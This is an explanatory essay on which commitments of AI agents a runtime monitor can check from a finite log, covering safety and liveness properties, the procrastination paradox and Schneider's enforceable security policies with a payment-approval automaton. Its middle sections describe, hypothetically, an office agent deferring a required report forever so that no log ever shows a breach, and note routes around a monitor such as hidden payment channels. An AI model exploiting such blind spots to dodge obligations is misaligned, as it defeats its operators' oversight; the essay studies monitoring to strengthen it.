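# Which commitments of AI agents can be checked from a finite record of their behavior

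## What it means to check a commitment against a finite log

Runtime verification checks a system by observing it as it runs. A program called a monitor reads the system's actions in order, compares them with a written requirement, and returns a verdict that the system has met the requirement, has broken it, or may still do either. Because the method doesn't need a model of the system's inner workings, it suits AI agents, programs in which a large language model chooses actions such as sending an email or paying a bill and carries them out through software tools. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, as the dominant language for specifying what such agents must do. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) gives a typical obligation: the agent must have approval for an object before it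 does anything irreversible to it.

A monitor only ever has a finite record, though, and much of what people ask of an agent concerns an unlimited future. Consider an office agent that pays invoices, prepares a report and answers requests from staff. Its operator holds it to four commitments:

- NEVER: the agent makes no payment without approval.
- ONCE: the agent delivers the report eventually.
- EACH: the agent answers every request eventually.
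- EACH-24: the agent answers every request within 24 hours.

A record shows a breach of NEVER as soon as it happens, but no finite record can show a breach of ONCE, because the report might still come later. Computer scientists use the term "monitorability" for the question of which commitments a record can settle, though they disagree about its exact definition. Here the term refers to logs of behavior, not to how readable a model's written reasoning is.

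### Traces, logs and verdicts

A *trace* is the complete sequence of the agent's observable states or actions, which the theory treats as infinite. If the agent stops, *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) repeats its last state forever, and *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties* (Manna and Pnueli, 1990) also allows padding with dummy events. This lets one definition cover both agents that halt and agents that do not. A *log* is the finite beginning of a trace that the monitor has read so far.

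Every real agent will be switched off some day, but Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) give a reason in *The Infinite, in Finite Time* to keep the infinite sequences. Logics built for finite sequences treat each sequence as completed, whereas a log is an unfinished piece of something longer. The difference matters for ONCE. If Tuesday's log contains no report, the agent has failed if the log is a completed run, but not yet if it is only the beginning of one. For NEVER, the two readings flag the same logs. *PrefixGuard* (2026), which presents a method for warning of failures in language-model agents, uses a finite-trace logic, but its rules in that logic are all of NEVER's kind.

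A *property* is any set of traces. A commitment's property is the set of all traces in which the agent keeps it. EACH therefore contains the traces of diligent agents and every trace in which nobody asks for anything.

A log *refutes* a commitment when every infinite trace that starts with the log breaks the commitment, and *confirms* it when every such trace keeps it. Kupferman and Vardi (2001), in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, call a refuting log a *bad prefix* and a confirming log a *good prefix*. Many logs are neither, and for these a correct monitor outputs a question mark. A verdict of refuted or confirmed never needs revision as the log grows, because every trace that starts with the extended log also starts with the original. Bollig (2026), in the lecture notes *Runtime Verification*, proves that this also holds in a more general setting, where the monitor may observe only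 part of what happens.

The verdict depends on which continuations count as possible. Classical runtime verification, as Bollig describes it, assumes that the monitor observes everything the commitment mentions and that the system is a complete black box, which might do anything next. Under that assumption, an agent that has answered ten thousand requests within minutes may still never answer the next one. Someone who knew more about the agent could rule out some continuations and perhaps reach a verdict sooner.

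Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a compact notation for such properties. It builds formulas from statements about a single moment, such as "a request arrives", using a few operators, three of which matter here. G φ, "always φ", holds at a given moment if φ holds then and at every later moment. F φ, "eventually φ", holds if φ holds then or at some later moment. φ U ψ, "φ until ψ", holds if ψ holds then or at some later moment and φ holds at every moment before that. This is the "strong" until, so φ U ψ is false if ψ never holds, even if φ holds forever.

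### Safety, liveness, guarantee and morbidity

Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, introduced the basic distinction while looking for a way to prove programs correct when several processes run at once and the number of possible execution orders makes exhaustive testing hopeless. A safety property, on Lamport's informal account, states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. In the paper's running example one process puts messages into a buffer and another takes them out. It is a safety property that the first process never adds a message to a full buffer and the second never takes one from an empty buffer. That a program terminates when its input is correct is a liveness property. (According to Lamport's own note on the paper, both words come from the theory of Petri nets, where they have formally very different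 meanings.)

Alpern and Schneider turned the informal account of liveness into an exact definition and also defined safety formally. They reason that if a "bad thing" happens, it happens at an identifiable point, and nothing the program does afterwards can make up for it. A liveness property, in contrast, can still be satisfied by some continuation of any finite log. If some log had no such continuation, that log would itself be a bad thing, and the property that forbids it would be in part a safety property. Here are the two definitions with their quantifiers written out, along with the two classes that result from negating them.

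- A property is a *safety* property if, for every trace that breaks it, there is a finite beginning of that trace such that every continuation of the beginning breaks it.
- A property is a *guarantee* property if, for every trace that keeps it, there is a finite beginning of that trace such that every continuation of the beginning keeps it.
- A property is a *liveness* property if, for every finite log, there is a continuation that keeps it.
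- A property is a *morbidity* property if, for every finite log, there is a continuation that breaks it.

"Guarantee" is Manna and Pnueli's term; many authors say "co-safety" instead. Less formally, every violation of a safety property shows up in some log, as does every fulfilment of a guarantee property. No log can refute a liveness property or confirm a morbidity property. The negation of a safety property is a guarantee property, and the negation of a liveness property is a morbidity property. For instance, the negation of NEVER is "at some point the agent pays without approval", and one such payment is enough to confirm it.

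Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç, in *Quantitative Safety and Liveness*, describe refutation as "always for safety, never for liveness". This does not cover confirmation, and a finite log can confirm some liveness commitments, such as ONCE. ONCE is a liveness property because the agent can still deliver the report whatever the log contains, so every log has a continuation that keeps the commitment. It is also a guarantee property, because in any trace that keeps it the report arrives at some moment, and the log up to that moment confirms the commitment no matter what comes later. Bauer (2010), in *Monitorability of ω-regular languages*, makes the same observation about formulas of the form F p. The guarantee class fits Lamport's informal phrase, that something must happen, about as well as the standard definition of liveness does, and Amjad and colleagues mention it as an alternative way to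 make the phrase precise.

### The commitments worked through

The table sorts the four commitments and a fifth that combines the report with a deadline. F≤24 means "within 24 hours", and "approved" means the log already contains an approval for the payment at hand.

| Commitment | In temporal logic | Can a log refute it? | Can a log confirm it? | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEVER | G(pay → approved) | Yes, by an unapproved payment | No | safety, morbidity |
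| ONCE | F report | No | Yes, by the delivery | liveness, guarantee |
| EACH | G(request → F answer) | No | No | liveness, morbidity |
| EACH-24 | G(request → F≤24 answer) | Yes, by 24 hours without an answer | No | safety, morbidity |
| Report within 24 hours | F≤24 report | Yes, by 24 hours without a report | Yes, by a delivery in time | safety, guarantee |

A single breach in the log refutes NEVER or EACH-24, but a log without breaches can't confirm either, since the next payment may go through without approval and the next request may wait for 25 hours. Checking EACH-24 also requires clock times in the log. Aceto, Achilleos, Francalanza and colleagues (2019) write in *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* that finite behavior cannot, in general, establish that a program satisfies a safety property. The last row of the table is an exception. "Deliver the report within 24 hours" is a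 safety property, because a day without a report refutes it, but a delivery in the third hour confirms it. The deadline runs only once, from the start, so a 24-hour log always settles whether the commitment was kept. In a classification of eight formulas, Bollig treats "p holds at the next step" the same way, with a deadline of one step.

No finite log can confirm or refute EACH, which requires every request to be followed by an answer. Any log u could continue with an endless run of answers and no new requests. Every request in u would then have an answer after it, so the full trace would keep EACH, which means u does not refute it. The same log could also continue with an endless run of requests and no answers. That trace would break EACH, so u does not confirm it either. Amjad and colleagues give this argument.

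The formula lets a single answer discharge all earlier requests, but the argument also holds if every request needs its own answer. A finite log contains only finitely many open requests, so the agent could still keep the commitment by answering them one by one, provided no new requests arrive. It could also break the commitment by ignoring one new request forever. Both continuations are possible whatever u contains, so a log in which a request has gone unanswered for three years settles no more than an empty log does. EACH is not unusual in this respect. Bauer, whose own example is the requirement that every request eventually get an answer, observes that most liveness properties in the literature are not suited to monitoring, since they may have neither good nor bad prefixes that would settle them.

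A monitor can use a technique called formula progression, which rewrites the commitment after each observed state into what the rest of the trace must still satisfy. NEVER stays the same until an unapproved payment turns it into "false", and ONCE stays F report until the delivery turns it into "true". EACH becomes "an answer eventually, and EACH" after a request and returns to EACH after the answer, so it never becomes "true" or "false", however long the monitor runs. Amjad and colleagues prove, and the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL has checked, that progression produces a trivially true formula exactly on the good prefixes and a trivially false one exactly on the bad prefixes. A working monitor also has to recognize that a formula is trivial, which can take a lot of computation. The formula "p at the next step, or not p at the next step" is true before any step has occurred, but a program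 that only simplifies formulas locally would not detect this until a step later.

Simple safety rules need only small automata. The hand-written rules in *PrefixGuard* compile into automata with two to four states. Each automaton has a "bad" state, which it enters exactly when it has read a bad prefix and never leaves.

### Every commitment splits into a safety part and a liveness part

Suppose the operator adds the commitment that the agent makes no payment until approval, and that approval does come. In LTL this is (not pay) U approval. A trace can breach it in two ways: the agent may pay before approval, which a finite log can show, or approval may never come while the agent waits forever without paying, which no finite log can show. The commitment is not a safety property, because the endless wait is a breach without a bad prefix, and it is not a liveness property, because nothing that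 happens later can repair a premature payment. It is a guarantee property, because a finite log confirms it once approval arrives with no earlier payment. Alpern and Schneider split this pattern into a safety property, "no payment comes before approval", and a liveness property, "approval eventually comes". A trace keeps the commitment exactly when it satisfies both properties.

They proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The short proof relies on one construction, the closure.

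The closure of a property P, written cl(P), contains every trace whose finite beginnings can each be continued to a trace in P. So a trace belongs to cl(P) when no log taken from it refutes P. Every trace in P belongs to cl(P), since it is a continuation of each of its own beginnings.

The closure cl(P) is a safety property. If a trace lies outside cl(P), then some beginning of it has no continuation in P. Every trace with that beginning therefore lies outside cl(P), so the beginning refutes cl(P), as the definition of safety requires.

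Next, let L consist of the traces in P together with all traces outside cl(P). L is a liveness property because every log has a continuation in L. If a log has a continuation in P, that continuation is also in L. If it has none, all of its continuations lie outside cl(P) and are therefore in L.

Finally, any trace in both cl(P) and L is in P, because every member of L that is not in P lies outside cl(P). This completes the proof that P is the intersection of cl(P) and L.

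The construction gives a slightly different liveness part for the approval example than the division by hand. The closure is still "no payment comes before approval". The only traces in the closure that break the commitment are those in which neither a payment nor an approval ever happens, so L is "a payment or an approval eventually happens". This is weaker than "approval eventually comes", but it has the same effect when combined with the safety part, since the first of the two events must then be the approval. A commitment can thus have more than one liveness part. Either version rules out an agent that does nothing, which the safety part alone would allow. Manna and Pnueli warn specification writers about this problem, using the rule that two processes must never be in their critical sections together. A useless program that lets neither process in satisfies that rule.

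For each of the four running examples, the construction returns only the original commitment and the set of all traces, which rules nothing out. NEVER and EACH-24 equal their own closures, so their liveness part is the set of all traces. For ONCE and EACH, the closure, which is the safety part, contains all traces. A monitor that checks only the safety part of EACH therefore accepts every trace.

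A second theorem in the same paper is that every property is also the intersection of two liveness properties, as long as the agent has at least two distinct states. NEVER, for example, is the intersection of "either the agent never pays without approval, or from some point on it is idle for ever" and "either the agent never pays without approval, or from some point on it is busy for ever". No log refutes either commitment alone, because any log can be followed by endless idleness or endless work. But no trace ends in both, so a trace that keeps both commitments keeps NEVER, and a single unapproved payment refutes the pair. An operator therefore cannot judge a list of commitments one item at a time, because a log may refute the list as a whole even when no log can refute any single item.

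Amjad and colleagues prove a dual decomposition for confirmation, in which every property is the union of a guarantee property and a morbidity property. The guarantee property contains the traces for which some finite log is enough to confirm the commitment, and the morbidity property contains the remaining traces in which the agent keeps it.

### The same picture in terms of open and closed sets

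The word "closure" comes from topology, which also gives a simple description of the classes. Two different traces are at distance 2⁻ⁿ if they agree on exactly their first n states, so the later they first differ, the closer they are. All the traces that share a given log then form a ball, which is the set of traces within a certain distance of any one of them. A set is open if every member has a ball around it that lies inside the set. The set of traces that keep a commitment is therefore open if each of them has a finite beginning all of whose continuations keep it, which is the definition of a guarantee property. A set is closed if its complement is open. The set of traces that keep a commitment is therefore closed if every trace that breaches it has a finite beginning all of whose continuations breach it, which is the definition of a safety property.

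Liveness properties are the dense sets, which are those that intersect every ball. The only set that is both closed and dense is the set of all traces, so a commitment that rules out any trace cannot be both a safety property and a liveness property. Some sets are both closed and open, such as "deliver the report within 24 hours". Alpern and Schneider concede that nobody could prove a definition of safety or liveness correct, because "good things" and "bad things" are not well defined, but they take the simplicity of the topological description as a sign that the definitions capture a real distinction.

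EACH and its complement are both dense in the set of traces. A longer log gives a smaller ball of traces, but every ball contains some that keep EACH and some that break it, much as every interval of real numbers, however small, contains both rational and irrational numbers.

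## Whether an agent bound only to act "eventually" can put it off forever

Suppose the office agent never delivers the report. It is easy to run together three claims about this agent:

- No monitor ever catches it, because no finite log refutes ONCE.
- It may have no reason, on any day, to stop deferring.
- It breaks ONCE all the same, because its complete trace contains no report.

The claims about detection and breach follow from the definitions, but the claim about reasons depends on what the agent values and how it reasons about its own future.

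### Whether a violation needs a date

Some researchers in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, doubt that ONCE expresses an obligation at all. *Strategic Deontic Temporal Logic as a Reduction to ATL* (Broersen, 2006) discusses "achievement obligations", which require an agent to bring about something that does not yet hold. One example is the obligation to stop smoking at some time in the future. Because the smoker can claim on any day that he will stop later, Broersen infers that nobody can violate this obligation, and adds that most deontic logicians would agree that "obligations that cannot be violated are no obligations at all". *A Real-Time Semantics for Norms with Deadlines* (Hindriks and van Riemsdijk, 2013) makes the same point about a seller who owes the buyer a receipt but has no deadline, and adds that agents may lack the motivation to fulfill such an obligation.

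The smoking example shows only that there is no day on which the smoker is in violation, which is a weaker conclusion than Broersen's. But someone who smokes every day of an endless life never stops, so "at some time the agent stops" is false of that life. The violation belongs to the whole trace and has no date. The two sides disagree about whether a violation without a date is enough to make something a duty.

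Broersen wants obligations to have a date because they should influence what an agent decides to do now, and an obligation the agent can't violate doesn't. He accepts undated obligations as a designer's specifications. For example, a designer might require an agent to divide its deliberation fairly among its goals. The design might fail to meet this requirement, but the agent can't choose another design, so it need not consider the requirement.

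*Event Systems and Access Control* gives undated obligations this second role. As a first approximation, it treats an obligation as a liveness property. The paper argues that an obligation to do one thing does not forbid everything else in the meantime, since a user who must change a password has to log in first. On its "strict" reading, the required event must eventually occur whenever the obligation arises, which is the form of EACH. On its "weak" reading, the obligation also lapses if the condition behind it stops holding. A developer can then try to prove, without a log, that the system meets its obligations. The paper grants that a real-time deadline, such as a payment due by the end of the month, may be more natural in some applications.

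Broersen also considers a borrower who must return a library book some day and burns it. The burning seems to violate the obligation at a definite time, but a monitor could report a violation only if it could rule out every future in which the book is returned. Broersen notes that burning the book would not be irrevocable if the borrower could reproduce exactly the same book. One could try to make undated obligations checkable by reading this one as "do not destroy the possibility of returning the book". Broersen calls that reading contrived, and it also seems too weak, because a borrower could satisfy it by keeping the book forever. It also doesn't help with an obligation to stop smoking, since it is hard to see how a smoker could destroy the possibility of stopping.

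### What the agent gains by waiting

Suppose the agent loses 10 units of whatever it values when it delivers the report, and gains nothing. It discounts the future by 1% a day, so it counts a loss tomorrow as 99% of the same loss today. From today's point of view, delivering tomorrow loses it only 9.90, so waiting a day reduces the loss by 0.10. Tomorrow the agent faces the same choice, and waiting reduces the loss by 0.10 again. Seen from the first day, the loss is 3.66 if it delivers after 100 days, 0.26 if it delivers after a year, and zero if it never delivers. The agent therefore prefers to delay on every day, and every daily log is consistent with compliance.

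Never delivering is the best outcome by the agent's own standard, and the agent makes no plan that it later abandons, so it isn't weak-willed. But the example depends on delivery leaving the agent worse off. If delivery also brought the agent a benefit of 12 on the same day, delivering today would be worth 2 and delivering tomorrow only 1.98, so the same discounting would make the agent deliver at once.

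A penalty for breaking ONCE would not change the agent's choice, because no log ever proves the breach and so the penalty never falls due. A charge for delay would. If the operator charges the agent an amount c for each day without a report, another day's delay saves 0.10 and costs c, so the agent delivers at once when c exceeds 0.10. The operator doesn't have to show that the agent has broken ONCE in order to collect, since the log shows whether the report has arrived yet. (A deadline with a penalty concentrates the charge on a single day.)

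O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Incentives for procrastinators*, study a harder version of the operator's problem. Their agents are time-inconsistent (they make plans they no longer want to follow when the time comes), and the cost of the task varies at random, so some waiting is efficient. If only the agent knows how the costs are distributed, the operator often can't bring about the efficient outcome. The best available incentives then typically punish delay more as time passes. A flat charge is enough in the example above because the agent is time-consistent and the cost never changes.

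Schiavone, Cohen and McIlraith, in *It's Rational for AI Agents to Procrastinate*, analyze games in which several agents must complete a task by taking a costly action a given number of times within T time steps. They find that a rational agent tends to delay its share of the work, a pattern they call "critical completion", and illustrate this in experiments with reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards. Their results support the claim that delay can be rational, but their games, unlike ONCE, have a last time step.

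### A prize that grows with waiting

An agent can also defer forever when it wants to act. Suppose an agent receives t units of reward if it presses a button on day t, and it doesn't discount later rewards. Waiting one more day always adds a unit, so there is no best day to press. But an agent that always waits gets nothing, which is worse than pressing on any day after day 0. Never acting is therefore the agent's worst outcome here, whereas it was the best in the report example, and the agent reaches it through choices that each look like an improvement.

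*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes an agent that can either tap a whole reservoir or give something up to maintain it for another time step. If the agent believes it has unlimited time, it keeps maintaining the reservoir and never taps it. In a gambling version, the agent can quit or flip a coin again, and the first tails wipes out its winnings and adds a further loss. A naive calculation can assign infinite expected value to never quitting, although an agent that never quits loses as soon as the game ends.

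Discounting ends the delay here, although it caused the delay with the report. At a discount of 1% a day, pressing on day t is worth t × 0.99ᵗ as seen from the start. This value rises until day 99, is the same on day 100 and falls afterwards, so the agent presses on day 99 or 100, for a value of about 36.6. If the prize grew by 2% a day instead, it would grow faster than the discount reduced it, and again no day would be best.

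If the prize has an upper limit, the agent can settle for a prize close to that limit. If pressing the button on day t yields 1 − (1/2)ᵗ, waiting always increases the prize, but by day 10 less than 0.001 remains to be gained. An agent that stops waiting once the remaining gain is below 0.001 will press the button, though this threshold is arbitrary and a smaller one would yield slightly more.

### The procrastination paradox

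In the procrastination paradox, an agent wants a button pressed, doesn't care when, and gains nothing by waiting. Eliezer Yudkowsky described it in a 2013 technical report. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, examine it for agents that can rewrite their own code. Such an agent has a default action and departs from it only when it has a formal proof that the alternative is at least as good. Here the default is to press the button, and the alternative is to leave it to the agent's next version, which will face the same choice.

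*Results from MIRI's December workshop* (Fallenstein, 2013) lays out the argument clearly, using an endless chain of agents numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Agent n uses a formal theory Tₙ, a set of axioms from which it derives proofs. A theory Tₙ *trusts* Tₙ₊₁ if, for every sentence S, Tₙ proves "if S is provable in Tₙ₊₁, then S". The argument starts by supposing that every theory in the chain trusts the next.

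1. Each agent follows the rule "press only if I cannot prove that a later agent will".
2. Agent n considers agent n+1, which follows the same rule. Either agent n+1 presses, or it has found a proof in Tₙ₊₁ that a still later agent will.
3. Because Tₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁, agent n can infer that anything agent n+1 has proved is true.
4. In both cases, a later agent presses. Agent n has now proved this in Tₙ, so it does not press.
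5. The same argument is available to every agent in the chain, so nobody presses.

Every theory in the chain proves that somebody will press the button, and this is false.

The agents can't avoid the chain by sharing a single theory that trusts itself, because no consistent theory strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can do this. The theory would have to prove "if S is provable here, then S" for every statement S. Taking S to be "0 = 1", it would have to prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. Löb's theorem extends this to every S by showing that such a theory proves "if S is provable here, then S" only when it already proves S.

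An agent that uses only ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, therefore can't give this argument even for a harmless rewrite of itself that also uses ZFC. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle. Fallenstein and Soares point out that it helps in the button case, because the agent can't prove that leaving the button to its successor is safe, so it takes the default action and presses it.

### What "only nonstandard models" means

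Marcello Herreshoff constructed an infinite chain of consistent theories in which each trusts the next. But the procrastination argument yields a proof that the theories in every such chain have only nonstandard models.

A model of a theory is a collection of objects in which all the axioms are true. The standard model of arithmetic is the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. A nonstandard model has extra objects that nobody could reach by counting up from 0. *Standard and Nonstandard Numbers*, an informal dialogue, gives the example of three extra objects arranged in a loop, so that adding 3 to any of them leads back to it. Another axiom can exclude such loops, but no set of first-order axioms that is true of the ordinary numbers excludes every kind of extra object.

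If the objects stand for days, every model of these theories contains a day on which somebody presses the button. Nobody presses it on day 0, day 1 or any other ordinary day, so that day must be one of the extra objects, which come after all the ordinary days. A theory in the chain can therefore prove that an agent keeps ONCE even though its trace, which has only ordinary days, contains no report. Such a proof is no evidence that the report will arrive. A commenter on *Results from MIRI's December workshop* noticed that the proof of the theorem assumes that arithmetic can define the list of theories, and Fallenstein agreed. Any list that a program can generate meets this condition.

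A weaker form of trust avoids the problem. Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, builds an endless chain in which each theory Tₙ proves only that the next, Tₙ₊₁, is consistent. If ZFC is consistent, every theorem of these theories is true of the natural numbers. Tₙ can still prove that Tₙ₊₁ is right about one class of sentences, those of the form "for every x, φ(x)" where a program can check φ(x) for any given x. If Tₙ₊₁ proved a false sentence of this kind, there would be a counterexample, which Tₙ₊₁ could verify by calculation. Tₙ₊₁ would then prove a contradiction, but Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

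"The world is not destroyed before time t, for every t" has this form if a program can simulate the world, and so does NEVER. ONCE does not, because if "somebody presses the button" is false, no calculation for a single day would show that it is false. So an agent can rely on an endless line of successors to keep a commitment whose breach would show in a finite log, but on this construction it can't rely on them in the same way to do something eventually.

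### Replies to the paradox

One reply is that the relation between an agent and its successors should be *well-founded*, meaning it has no infinite descending chain. In the simplest case Fallenstein and Soares describe, T₀ is ZFC, and an agent using any higher theory trusts the theory just below it. An agent that starts with T₇ can approve seven rewrites. The last agent uses T₀ and has no lower theory to trust, so it presses the button. This guarantees the press but limits how often the agent can approve a successor in this way, and Fallenstein and Soares do not find it satisfactory. A more flexible option would be for the first agent to choose any finite number and count down from it. The agent would certainly act, but a monitor that couldn't read the counter would see the same logs as before.

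A second reply is to make pressing the button worth less the longer the agent waits. If pressing is worth 1 today and 0.99 tomorrow, the agent can't soundly prove that waiting is at least as good, so it presses. Fallenstein and Soares also show that with discounted rewards, the comparison the agent has to prove takes the form "for every x, φ(x)", to which the weaker kind of trust applies. But discounting replaces the original goal, under which timing didn't matter, with a preference for acting early. It also doesn't help with the costly report, where discounting is the reason for the delay.

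Replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't remove the paradox. Reflective oracles are meant to let programs reason about one another without formal proofs. Such an oracle answers questions about how likely a program is to output 1, even when that program consults the same oracle. Let Bₙ mean that agent n or a later one presses, and suppose agent n must press if Bₙ₊₁ has probability below 1 but may otherwise do as it likes. If Bₙ had probability below 1, so would Bₙ₊₁, because Bₙ is true whenever Bₙ₊₁ is. Agent n would then have to press, which would make Bₙ certain. Every Bₙ must therefore have probability 1. But then no agent has to press, and the oracle can consistently answer both that nobody presses and that somebody eventually will. Fallenstein and Soares report that a probabilistic logic by Paul Christiano and colleagues fails in almost the same way.

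No real agent has infinite time, and the paradox disappears if the agents take this into account. If all the agents know which of them is the last, that one has nobody to defer to and presses the button, although every earlier agent may have waited. If there is a 1% chance each day that the operator will switch the agent off, waiting risks the button never being pressed, so the agent presses it at once. But if each of forty agents waits because it assumes it will have a successor, and the operator shuts down the fortieth without replacing it, the button is never pressed.

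An agent can put off the costly report forever even if it won't run forever. Suppose it doesn't discount but faces a constant 1% chance of being switched off each day. Its expected cost is 10 if it delivers today and 9.90 if it plans to deliver tomorrow, the same numbers as in the original example. So it keeps waiting, runs for 100 days on average, and delivers nothing. Its failure is clear only once the operator has switched it off.

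### A rescue that can wait

*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) describes a case in which indefinite delay would harm someone. An agent has to carry a package across a narrow bridge, where it might collide with people and push them into the water. People might also fall in by accident and need rescue. One way to train such an agent is to attach a cost to each forbidden outcome and limit the total cost. In the first version, people in the water soon drown, so the designer can assign a cost of 1 each to pushing someone in and to a drowning, and allow neither. Both outcomes are visible at a definite moment.

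Dargasz then changes the example so that the people in the water no longer drown, though they still can't get out by themselves. The agent still has a duty to pull them out, but the duty is no longer urgent, and "the agent eventually rescues the person" is a liveness property. Safety constraints alone can't enforce this property. A common way to enforce such constraints is a *shield*, a filter that replaces any unsafe action with a safe one. But at each step the agent can carry on with its delivery and still rescue the person later, so the shield never has an unsafe action to replace. It would let the agent deliver packages forever while the person stayed in the water.

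Dargasz concludes that duties of this kind need methods beyond safety constraints. The thesis treats rescue as a separate task that the agent can learn through rewards. For the delivery task, Dargasz suggests a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the same as in the report example, so a reward for rescue is worth more the sooner the agent earns it. This gives the agent a reason to act early, but unlike a shield, it doesn't guarantee anything about the agent's behavior.

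The case counts against the view that an undated duty is no duty, since it is hard to believe that the agent may leave someone in the water forever just because the duty sets no deadline. A defender of deadlines could answer that the example is urgent. A person stuck in a river is cold and frightened, and every hour makes this worse, so the duty we recognize may be to help within a reasonable time. Testing this answer requires an example in which waiting does no harm but never acting still seems wrong. Broersen's library book may come closer, if nobody else wants to read it.

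### What would settle the dispute

Experiments can partly settle whether a given agent has a reason to defer. An experimenter could vary the cost of a task and the daily charge for leaving it undone, and see whether the agent's delay changes with these incentives. How often agents fail to act later when asked to do so is also relevant, though this rate alone can't distinguish a preference for delay from forgetting.

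For agents that rely on proofs, the theorem rules out an endless chain of theories that are all true of the ordinary numbers and in which each fully trusts the next. It leaves open whether a weaker kind of trust could let an agent approve successors without limit and still ensure that one of them acts. Fallenstein and Soares described finding a fully satisfying solution as an open problem.

Whether a violation must happen at a particular time depends on what the commitment is for, so no experiment will settle it. An operator who wants grounds for a penalty needs a breach that can be found in a log, but a designer who wants to exclude bad programs doesn't. Suppose one agent's code contains no instruction to deliver a report, while another's will deliver it after a long delay. Their logs may be identical until the delivery, but a designer who can read the code already has a reason to reject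 the first agent.

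## The view that only commitments with a visible breach should count

An operator who wants every breach to show up in a log could refuse commitments like ONCE and EACH and hold the agent only to safety properties such as NEVER and EACH-24.

### The case for safety properties

Suppose the agent pays an invoice without approval at three o'clock on Tuesday. The log contains no breach of NEVER until the payment is recorded, so the breach can be dated to that moment. It can also be attributed to the agent, because the payment was the agent's own action. The proof is finite, and anyone who has the log can check it without predicting what the agent will do next. An operator who suspects a breach of ONCE has no comparable proof.

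Similar considerations shaped one of the first tools for runtime verification, the Monitoring and Checking framework of the late 1990s. Kannan, Kim and colleagues explain in *A Retrospective Look at the Monitoring and Checking (MaC) Framework* that they designed its specification language to describe past events because they wanted to detect breaches of safety properties without reasoning about possible futures. The time the monitor needs for each new event then depends on the length of the formula but not the length of the log, which matters for an agent that runs for months.

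Lamport, who introduced the distinction between safety and liveness, later told engineers that they would probably lose little by leaving liveness out of their specifications. He estimated that liveness typically takes up less than five percent of a specification, and that most of the benefit of writing one comes from the safety part. These remarks support the view only indirectly, because they are about finding errors in a design, not judging a running system from its log. Lamport also calls liveness philosophically important, and advises engineers to include it anyway because doing so is usually easy.

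### What a monitor can enforce by stopping the agent

A theorem supports this view. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider asked which rules a monitor can enforce if all it can do is terminate a program that is about to break one. Firewalls and most access controls in operating systems work this way. The monitor has a record of the program's steps so far and the step it is about to take, but no information about its code or what it will do after that. Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. The proof, which counts a run that stops as a complete run, has three steps.

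1. The monitor judges each run by itself, so the rule must be a property, that is, a set of acceptable runs.
2. The monitor can't rely on any future step. If a run would be unacceptable were it to end now, the monitor must prevent it from getting there, even if some continuation would have put things right. A rule it can enforce therefore never allows an acceptable run to have an unacceptable beginning.
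3. If the monitor rejects a run, it does so after finitely many steps. Every unacceptable run must therefore have a finite beginning that is already unacceptable.

So every unacceptable run has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair, which is the definition of a safety property.

ONCE shows the problem with counting commitments whose breach is never visible. On Tuesday the monitor has to decide whether to stop an agent that has not delivered its report. Stopping the agent means the report never arrives, but letting it continue only postpones the same decision until Wednesday.

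The converse of the theorem is false, because a monitor of this kind can't enforce every safety property. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. The monitor can't enforce this rule by stopping the program, because time keeps passing. EACH-24 has the same problem, because stopping the agent does not prevent a breach, although a log can show one. If Schneider's rule counted the program's steps instead of seconds, the monitor could enforce it by stopping the program before the limit, although the person waiting would still not get the resource.

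### An automaton for NEVER

Schneider specifies enforceable rules with *security automata*. A security automaton reads the agent's actions one at a time and changes its state after each. If it has no transition for the next action, the monitor terminates the agent. For NEVER, the state can be the set A of invoices that have an unused approval. A starts out empty, and the automaton has three transitions:

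- When someone approves invoice i, add i to A.
- When the agent tries to pay invoice i and i is in A, allow the payment and remove i from A.
- On any other action, leave A as it is.

The automaton has no transition for a payment of invoice i when i is not in A. It removes i from A after a payment so that one approval doesn't cover two payments. Here is its run on a short log.

| Step | Action | A afterwards | Result |
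|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | approve invoice 17 | {17} | continue |
| 2 | pay invoice 17 | empty | continue |
| 3 | send an email | empty | continue |
| 4 | approve invoice 18 | {18} | continue |
| 5 | pay invoice 17 | no transition | stop |

At step 5, the agent tries to pay invoice 17 a second time, so the first five steps form a bad prefix, but the first four do not. A monitor that only reads the log afterwards reports a breach at step 5. A monitor that sits between the agent and the payment tool terminates the agent before the payment goes through. The log then ends after step 4. NEVER has not been breached, but invoice 18 has been approved and not paid.

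The automaton protects the company only if "pay" covers every way of paying. Schneider warns that a system may offer many ways to send a message, some of them well hidden, and that a rule against sending must cover them all. For the office agent, "pay" would have to include both paying through the bank's website and emailing the bank to request a transfer. The agent must also be unable to alter A.

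### When no algorithm can recognize the breach

A monitor can use a bad prefix only if it can recognize it. *Foundations for the Run-Time Monitoring of Reactive Systems* (Viswanathan and Kim, 2005) accounts for this in its definition of monitorability. As Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier report the definition in *On the Expressiveness of some Runtime Validation Techniques*, a commitment is monitorable if it is a safety property and its violations are recursively enumerable. This means that some program eventually raises an alarm on every violation and never raises a false one.

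Some simple rules fail this condition. Suppose the agent writes and runs programs that take no input, and promises never to start one that would run forever. This is a safety property, because the log up to the start of such a program already contains the breach. But no algorithm can recognize all these logs. If one could, we could run it alongside any given program, and either the program would stop or the algorithm would identify it as one that never will. That would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved unsolvable.

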